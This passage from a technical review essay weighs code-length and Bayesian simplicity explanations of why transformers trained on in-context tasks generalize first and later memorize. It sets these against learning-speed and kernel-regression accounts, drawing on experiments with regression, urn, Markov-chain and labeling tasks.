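| Linear regression | mean R² 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | mean agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last column compares the formula's weight for M with the relative distance, which the researchers did not use in the fit. This is probably the more informative test, because where M and G make similar predictions, any mixture of them matches the transformer well, so a high score in the middle column doesn't necessarily mean the weight is right.

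The test points come from the same maps as the fitted ones, so the scores are mainly evidence that the formula can fill in gaps between similar conditions. They also cover only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave predicting behaviour on new tasks for later work, though that is where the difference between memorizing and generalizing matters most.

Some of the other tests are less independent than they look. The formula predicts that the weight of M follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The curves fit closely, but the researchers fitted the height, steepness and midpoint separately for each run. They also report that behaviour changes fastest near the crossover, but they calculated this from the fitted S-curves, which are steepest near their midpoint.

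Wider networks memorized more. Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward layers from 32 to 512 units and found that the fitted β fell exponentially as width increased, though they plot β without listing its values. They interpret this as larger networks penalizing complexity less. But a larger γ, which means the network learns more from each update, would also make the switch happen earlier. For a fixed number of tasks, halving the complexity gap gives the same N* as doubling γ, and only the sharpness of the switch differs. Fitting runs with different D can separate the two explanations, but it can't show what in a wider network causes the change.

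Size had a similar effect in the threshold experiments. Raventós and colleagues found that making their small transformers wider or deeper raised the number of tasks needed for generalization, while widening a larger transformer made no difference. Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold, as expected if it makes tables harder to store, but it also made predictions worse. In the image experiments of Singh, Chan and colleagues, a penalty on squared weights appeared to prevent the loss of in-context learning entirely.

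### Where the formula fails

All three fitted numbers were necessary. When the researchers removed β, the formula penalized complexity far too heavily. Without β, the 6,192-bit gap in the example above means prior odds of 2^6,192 to 1 against memorizing. With β = 0.5, the odds are about 2^46 to 1, which a modest amount of training can overcome. Removing α made memorization come much too fast, because each update then counted in full.

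One of these errors delays memorization and the other speeds it up, so they might partly cancel out in the literal two-part code, which has neither exponent. The published comparisons don't settle this, because they remove the parameters one at a time rather than all together.

In three of the classification conditions, where items had 16 numbers instead of 8, the formula failed even with all three parameters. With few items, M and G had nearly the same loss and their compressed programs were about the same size, so the formula did not strongly favor either, whereas the transformers clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in these three conditions only, but the formula still gave memorization too little weight in some cases.

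They suggest that storing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the input, which is plausible. The Python code doesn't reflect this difference, because a comparison that takes one line of Python can require several parts of a network to work together. But they chose the factor of five after seeing the mismatch. Unless such factors can be worked out beforehand, the formula can't predict which solution a transformer will prefer when the compressed programs are about equally long.

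The formula also fails at the end of training. It predicts that a network will eventually match M completely whenever M has the lower loss, but with a constant learning rate, the relative distance levelled off below 1, for example in the runs with 256 urns. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this to simulated annealing, which is more likely to reach the best solution if it reduces the randomness of its search slowly enough. When they gradually lowered the learning rate, the networks followed the predicted curve more closely.

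In the regression task, this remedy worked when the learning rate had first risen for 500 steps but not when it had risen for 5,000. In longer runs, the curve could level off even with a falling learning rate. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, so it can't predict when a network will stop short of memorizing.

The formula also doesn't describe the start of training. When N is zero, only the prior counts, so the formula wrongly predicts that an untrained network will behave like the generalizing predictor. In regression, transformers may first learn to predict the average output whatever the input. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the formula only once a network's predictions are close enough to some mixture of M and G. They set this cut-off at 10% of the range between the smallest and largest mismatch for regression and at 20% for the other two tasks.

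This weakens the answer to why networks generalize first. The formula explains why a network that has both predictors would initially favour the simpler one, but not how the network acquires the generalizing predictor or why it does so before learning the table, because the formula excludes the part of training where that happens.

Singh et al. (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, give a reason to doubt that in-context learning develops separately from the strategy that later replaces it. In their experiments, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own. It needed the other strategy to be developing slowly at the same time, and the two shared parts of the network. A formula that gives each predictor its own fixed complexity does not account for this kind of help.

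### Does a good fit support the code-length account?

The fit is good evidence for some trade-off between loss and complexity. To match the boundary between the two kinds of behaviour across 72 maps, the formula needs a penalty on M that grows with the number of tasks and evidence for M that grows with training. The estimates of K and the loss gaps come from the predictors, not the transformers, so the fit could have failed. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that a free-energy account of the same regression task leads to odds of a similar form.

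The fit doesn't show that networks trade one bit of model for one bit of data. With β below 1, no code could give every predictor of this kind a codeword of length K^β. There are 2^8,192 tables of 8,192 bits. With β = 0.5, each would have a scaled length of 90.5 bits, but codewords of about that length can distinguish only around 2^90 tables. The formula can still be used to compare two predictors, since the comparison depends only on their relative odds. But the scaled lengths keep little more than the order of the original ones, so calling them description lengths would be misleading.

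Researchers also disagree about whether the networks are Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call the generalizing behaviour non-Bayesian, because M is the best predictor for someone who knows the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the behaviour is approximately Bayesian for a learner who also prefers simple predictors and learns slowly from data. But almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal with enough freedom to choose the prior. Their claim is informative to the extent that the compressors fix K in advance, but adjusting α, β and γ to match the network makes it less so.

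Cagnetta and Christensen derive the order of the two solutions on the urn task without fitting anything. The mixtures of D urns contain D(m − 1) free numbers. An ideal learner gains about ½ log N nats of information about each of them from N sequences, the same amount that a regular two-part code uses to state a parameter. One more sequence adds about D(m − 1)/2N nats. If each sequence has C balls, the learner's excess loss over the memorizing predictor is therefore

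D(m − 1) / (2NC) nats per ball.

With 512 urns, 32 types of ball and sequences of 128 balls, the excess is 0.048 nats after 1,280 sequences. The data needed to learn the table is thus proportional to D. The generalizing predictor is much easier to learn, because it is a linear function of the counts, up to a constant factor. That function has about m² parameters, or 1,024 here, regardless of the number of urns. The transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained matched both predictions closely.

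This result partly supports the code-length account. The excess loss, summed over all the sequences, is the extra length of a prequential code for a learner that starts without the table, so a longer table takes more data to learn. But the derivation doesn't give simple programs a higher prior or use an exponent such as β. It also measures data by the number of sequences in the training set, while Wurgaft and colleagues count updates, so their α may partly reflect slow optimization rather than a lack of information.

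A rival explanation doesn't require two competing predictors. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) applies kernel regression to the regression task. Kernel regression predicts an output by combining the training outputs according to how similar their inputs are. The measure of similarity is fixed in advance, so the method can't develop new internal features or circuits. Even so, its error on new functions first fell as the amount of data grew, then rose again as it memorized the training functions.

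They explain this by splitting the memorizing predictor into polynomials of increasing degree, which kernel regression learns in that order. The parts up to degree three come close to ridge regression. The simplest approximation to ridge regression multiplies the new x by a sum of products of earlier x and y values, so each term is a product of three quantities from the input. The higher-degree parts then move the prediction towards the nearest training function. On this view, the model generalizes first because it has learned only the lower-degree parts of the memorizing predictor.

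The two explanations imply different results when the number of tasks stays the same but their arrangement changes. Turnbull and Simon chose training functions with fewer of the higher-order patterns that distinguish a finite sample from a bell-shaped distribution, and transformers trained on them memorized substantially later. They conclude that the timing depends on how closely the tasks resemble that distribution, not on how many there are. A table with the same number of functions takes about the same number of bits, so its length can't explain the delay. The formula could account for it only if the new functions also reduced the loss gap between M and G, which one can calculate directly from the two predictors.

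## What do other studies of in-context learning say about the code-length account?

Other studies support a trade-off between fit and simplicity, but not always the same one. Next-token training rewards a network for fitting each prompt with a short description, but that leaves open whether the weights hold a table of tasks or a general method. Experiments on learning speed are harder to reconcile with the code-length account. In some, researchers changed which solution a network adopted without changing the length or accuracy of either solution.

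### Next-token loss as a prequential code

With a prequential code, the sender and receiver retrain a network after every item. A transformer reading a prompt also updates its predictions after every item, but its weights stay fixed and its activations carry what it has learned so far. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, treat the fixed weights as a learning algorithm and the activations after each item as the model that the algorithm has fitted to the items so far. The summed next-token loss on a sequence is then exactly the sequence's prequential code length. To keep this sum small, the learning algorithm has to predict well after only a few items. An algorithm that fits complicated models to short prompts will mispredict the next item, so training should favour algorithms that fit simple ones.

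The receiver also needs T, so the full bound is

K(S) ≤ L(S; T) + K(T).

With a single sequence, T could contain the sequence itself, and L would be zero. With many sequences, the sender still states T only once, so a learner of a million bits adds an average of 1,000 bits per sequence if there are 1,000 sequences, and one bit per sequence if there are a million. The argument therefore requires many tasks, a learner that is simple compared with all of them together, and good performance on new tasks. It also requires an architecture that can express a good learning algorithm and training that finds it.

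These assumptions matter when training tasks repeat. The memorizing predictor then has the lower next-token loss, and so the shorter prequential code on the training tasks. If the weights already store a function, selecting it takes only a few bits, however arbitrary its coefficients. Next-token loss favors models that are simple relative to what the weights contain. Only the K(T) term counts the bits needed to store the functions, and ordinary training doesn't include that term.

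### Where transformers compress well and badly

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the argument by comparing a standard in-context learner with a control that minimized only training error. In both, a transformer summarized the prompt in a short vector, and a small network used the vector to label a query. The standard learner trained on queries that were not in the prompt, while the control trained on queries from the prompt. The short vector kept the control from looking up the label in the prompt.

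The tasks were linear functions of three inputs, sums of three sine waves, and a version of the game Mastermind. In Mastermind, the network must use random guesses to work out a hidden code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6. For each guess, it predicts how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct regardless of place.

With long prompts, the standard version and the control predicted new items equally well. With short prompts, the standard version did better on all three tasks, and its lead was larger on the harder ones. The researchers also replaced the small network with a polynomial to read its coefficients. Given 15 noisy points from a linear or cubic function, the control used high powers to fit the noise, while the standard version stayed closer to the true curve. With short prompts, the standard version also did better than networks trained from scratch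 on the same examples by gradient descent, with or without regularization.

On the Mastermind task, transformers also compressed worse than they could have. There are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, codes, so specifying one takes 20.7 bits. An ideal learner could start with all codes equally likely and rule out those that contradict the answers. Its total loss would never exceed 20.7 bits, however many guesses it saw, because the code determines every answer. A learner whose loss levelled off at 0.1 bits per guess would pass that total after 207 guesses. With enough examples, networks trained by gradient descent predicted the answers better than the in-context transformer, which underfitted. Gradient descent can take as many steps as it needs, but Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a transformer has only one pass through its layers to fit the prompt and has to hold the result in its activations,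 which are far fewer than its weights.

The architecture also made a large difference. Of the models tested, only a transformer without the short summary vector did well on Mastermind. But on sequences with changing hidden states, that transformer did worse than state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a running memory.

GPT-4, a language model from 2023, failed on Mastermind even with a description of the game and examples in the prompt. It did worse than small transformers trained on the game, and worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted each answer at its frequency in the prompt. This result may not hold for newer models, but it shows that the assumption about new tasks can fail even after very broad training. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a related theoretical argument that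 a model's in-context performance on any task depends mathematically on the whole mixture of tasks in its pretraining.

### Choosing the simpler hypothesis within a prompt

Two hypotheses of different complexity can fit the same prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studies this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. In about half of the training sequences, the probabilities depended on the last symbol (order 1), and in the rest on the last three (order 3). Every sequence came from a new chain, so memorizing a table of chains would have been useless. An order-3 chain can imitate any order-1 chain by ignoring all but the last symbol, so both hypotheses fit an order-1 prompt.

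The trained transformers used the simpler hypothesis when it was sufficient. On order-1 prompts, they predicted from counts of what had followed the last symbol, and on order-3 prompts, from counts of what had followed the last three symbols. The result was the same with orders 1 and 2.

Deora and colleagues explain the choice by Bayesian inference. A more flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible sequences, so it gives less to any one of them. Suppose that in a sequence made up of two symbols, each symbol matches the previous one exactly three times in four, whatever came earlier. Over 128 predictions, the best-fitting chains of order 1 and order 2 both take 103.8 bits. But a learner that starts with every probability equally likely has to estimate two numbers for order 1 and four for order 2, which raises the totals to 109.6 and 113.1 bits. If both orders were equally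 likely at the start, the 3.5-bit difference makes order 1 about 11 times as probable as order 2.

The network makes this choice while its weights are fixed, because the simpler hypothesis predicts the prompt better, so the choice is not evidence that training favors simple weights. A network that always used order-3 counts might well have a shorter description, since it would not need a second procedure or a way of choosing between the two. The simplicity prior of Wurgaft and colleagues concerns the choice during training between storing a list of tasks and learning a general method.

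Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules for strings of bits. One rule was to copy the first bit, and the other was to take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 followed the copying rule, but the prior odds of the two rules are unknown. Copying may be far more common in GPT-4's training text than majority votes over three scattered positions.

### Loss against the local learning coefficient

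In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied how transformers come to memorize or generalize during training. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on linear functions with eight coefficients, for 150,000 steps and without weight decay. Networks trained on up to 128 functions ended close to the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to the generalizing one. Networks trained on 16 to 128 functions first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved away from it. The table shows when each network had its lowest loss on new functions.

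| Training functions | Step with the lowest loss on new functions |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 |
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

Their explanation is the crossover that the singular two-part code implies when one solution has a smaller local learning coefficient λ and another has a smaller loss. In its Bayesian form, the most probable solution after n examples minimizes roughly n × loss + λ ln n. The most probable solution therefore changes from a simpler generalizing one to a more accurate memorizing one once n is large enough.

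To check this, Carroll and colleagues calculated the losses of the two ideal predictors and estimated λ for the fully trained networks. As the number of functions grew, the loss gap shrank and the λ of the memorizing networks rose, passing that of the generalizing networks at about the point where transience began. With fewer functions, memorizing was both simpler and more accurate, so neither simplicity nor accuracy favored generalizing first. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a table of 15 functions was shorter than the rule.

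These measurements support the direction of the trade-off, but we can't use them to predict when the switch comes. The n in the formula is the number of independent examples in Bayesian learning, and nobody knows how to convert training steps into that number. The formula also leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n, and these can shift the switch. If the solutions differ by 20 in λ and by 0.01 nats in loss, the switch comes at about 19,800 examples, but a further constant of 50 nats in favour of generalizing would delay it to about 25,300.

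The estimates of λ are also incomplete. Because λ depends on the architecture, Carroll and colleagues could measure it only in trained networks, not for the ideal predictors. With 362 or more functions, no network memorized, so they had no memorizing solution to measure. Among the networks that did memorize, λ stopped rising once there were more than 32 functions, although the training step with the lowest loss on new functions moved from 3,180 with 32 functions to 14,700 with 128. If the plateau is real, the later switch would have to result from the shrinking loss gap. They suspect instead that these networks only partly matched the memorizing predictor.

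The theory also implies that every network should eventually memorize, but those trained on 362 or more functions did not. The researchers considered limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to keep changing as explanations, but did not reach a conclusion. This version of the trade-off also doesn't explain grokking. If a rule and a table have the same loss, the simpler one scores better under the formula from the start, so the formula doesn't explain why a network would memorize first.

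### How fast each circuit learns

The main rival to these explanations is that the network adopts whichever solution it learns first. In Nguyen and Reddy (2024), *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning*, a transformer sees 100 items drawn from a fixed set of D, each labeled +1 or −1. It then sees one of the 100 again without its label and must predict the label. The network can memorize all D labels, or it can find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. Networks memorized when D was well below about 10,000 and copied when it was well above.

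Nguyen and Reddy reduce the transformer to two separate parts whose scores add up. A feed-forward part sees only the last item and can memorize its label. An attention head copies labels from the prompt, and it has just two adjustable numbers. The first, β, sets how strongly the head attends to a matching item, and the second, w, sets how much the copied label counts. With N items in the prompt, both numbers start near zero and at first change at the rates

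dw/dt = (c/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N) × we^β,

where c is the average probability that the feed-forward part gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training, c is about 1/2, and it falls towards zero as the feed-forward part memorizes. Memorization therefore slows the growth of copying even though the two parts share no weights. If memorization finishes first, almost no loss remains to train the attention head, and copying never develops.

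When there are too many items to memorize, copying takes a time of about

N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀),

where β₀ is the starting value of β. With N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is 251 units of training time. Copying develops if this time is less than twice the total of c over the whole of training, which measures how long memorization takes. In separate experiments with 500 to 50,000 items, that total was finite, so the feed-forward part had enough room to memorize all of them. Capacity therefore did not cause the switch. The memorization time grew in proportion to about D^0.7. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold proportional to N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43, and the full transformers gave an exponent of 1.41.

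Doubling the number of items in the prompt raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, which a code-length account with fixed lengths would not predict. The doubling doesn't change the D stored labels, and it barely lengthens the copying rule. The β needed to put 90% of the head's attention on the match rises from 6.8 with 100 items to 7.5 with 200. The loss gap doesn't change either, because copying and memorizing can both predict the label perfectly.

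The starting weights matter for the same reason. In the formula, raising β₀ by 1 cuts the copying time by a factor of 2.7 and lowers the threshold by a factor of about 4. When Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold, each tended to learn copying either fairly early or not at all.

They also tried prompts with exactly 50 labels of each kind. Normally, the correct label is slightly more common than the other in the prompt, which pushes w in the right direction early on. Without this small push, the threshold was much higher and many networks never learned to copy. The rule and the table were the same, so their lengths can't explain the change.

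Copying could also be transient, but only when the attention head had a stronger weight penalty than the feed-forward part. Once copying has developed, w settles where

we^w = c₃/λ_w.

Here λ_w is the strength of the penalty, and c₃ falls as the feed-forward part memorizes. With a penalty of 0.001, w is 5.2 when c₃ is 1 and 0.57 when c₃ has fallen to 0.001. As memorization leaves less loss for the head to remove, the penalty shrinks the head. This can also be read in terms of code length, since unequal penalties correspond to a code in which attention weights take more bits than feed-forward weights. But the researchers chose those penalties, so the result doesn't show that training has such a bias by itself.

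### Four predictors and two thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) find that speed and capacity each set a different threshold. They trained two-layer transformers on D fixed first-order Markov chains, each with ten states, and compared the transformers with four ideal predictors.

| Predictor | Counts taken from the prompt | Prediction |
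|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | single states | how common each state has been |
| 2-Gen | neighbouring pairs | what has followed the current state |
| 1-Mem | single states | stored probabilities of the likeliest training chains |
| 2-Mem | neighbouring pairs | stored probabilities of the likeliest training chains |

With few chains, counts of single states usually identify the right chain, so 1-Mem predicts nearly as well as 2-Mem. Both do better than 2-Gen, which has to estimate the chain's probabilities from the prompt. As D grows, more chains have similar state frequencies and 1-Mem gets worse. Its loss must eventually exceed that of 2-Gen, which is the best predictor when the number of chains is unlimited. The ideal 2-Mem always does at least as well as 2-Gen on the training chains, but its advantage shrinks towards zero as D grows.

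Nearly all the transformers began with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more chains, they jumped from 1-Gen to 2-Gen, and later drifted towards 2-Mem if there were fewer than about 7,000 chains.

Starting with 1-Gen fits a preference for simple predictors, but Gibson and colleagues attribute the delay before 2-Gen to the slow growth of two attention strengths, driven by weak correlations in the sequences. In a simplified transformer, removing one of these correlations made attention to the previous state grow with the square of training time instead of linearly.

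The lower threshold provides the clearest test of whether speed or code length determines which solution a network learns. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of 2-Gen by reweighting the gradient for the first layer's attention to the previous state. The network still computed the same function for any given weights, so every solution kept the same description and the same loss, yet the threshold roughly doubled. A network trained on 150 chains would normally learn 2-Gen, but with this change it should learn 1-Mem instead.

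An account based only on fixed code lengths and losses predicts no shift. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also can't predict one unless its parameters change, because its learning-rate factor γ is the same for both predictors. A defender could argue that the altered gradient changes training's preference for simple solutions, but that claim would need independent evidence.

In another experiment, the researchers told the network which chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose tenfold. Both accounts can explain the increase. Knowing the chain speeds up memorization, but it also shortens the memorizing predictor's description, because the predictor no longer has to identify the chain.

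Below the upper threshold, networks eventually memorize whether or not they generalize first. Learning speed therefore determines whether they generalize first, while the lower loss of 2-Mem can explain why they end up memorizing. The time that networks spent at 2-Gen before their training loss fell below 2-Gen's grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − D)², so going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains would quadruple it. Extrapolating the share of chains that the networks memorized put the limit at about 5,000 chains instead of 7,000. Both limits are extrapolations, and no finite run can show that a network would never switch.

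A rough calculation suggests that the network's capacity could matter at the upper threshold but not at the lower one. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, and the network has about 91,000 weights. If it can store 3.6 bits per weight, like the language models of Morris and colleagues, it has room for about 39 bits per probability at the lower threshold of 94 chains, but only half a bit at the upper threshold of 7,000.

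The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives a finite switching time for any number of chains, D, because the ideal memorizing predictor always has some advantage. A network with limited capacity might lose that advantage. If its loss gap fell linearly to zero at 7,000 chains, the formula would give a switching time proportional to 1/(7,000 − D)^(1/(1−α)), provided the complexity gap changed little near the limit. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, as in the experiment. Testing this would require measuring the loss gap in real networks instead of using the gap between ideal predictors.

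Gibson and colleagues also traced how the networks compute these predictions. For 2-Gen, the first layer attends to the previous state, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. For 2-Mem, the first layer encodes neighbouring pairs, the second averages them into one vector that identifies the chain, and a final feed-forward block converts the vector into that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain, the network predicted with the other chain's probabilities. Both circuits use the first layer's attention to the previous state, so they are not independent in the way Nguyen and Reddy assume for their simpler task.

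The number of chains that a reduced model of the memorizing circuit could handle depended mainly on the size of the vector and the depth of the final block. Removing one hidden layer from that block cut the number tenfold. The same circuit learned to generalize when the vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and there were enough training chains. With few chains, it memorized even when the vector was large enough.

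A transformer can therefore implement 2-Gen in at least two ways, and one of them uses the circuit that otherwise memorizes. The compressed Python code that Wurgaft and colleagues use to estimate complexity would be identical for both, so its length can't show which circuit a transformer will learn.
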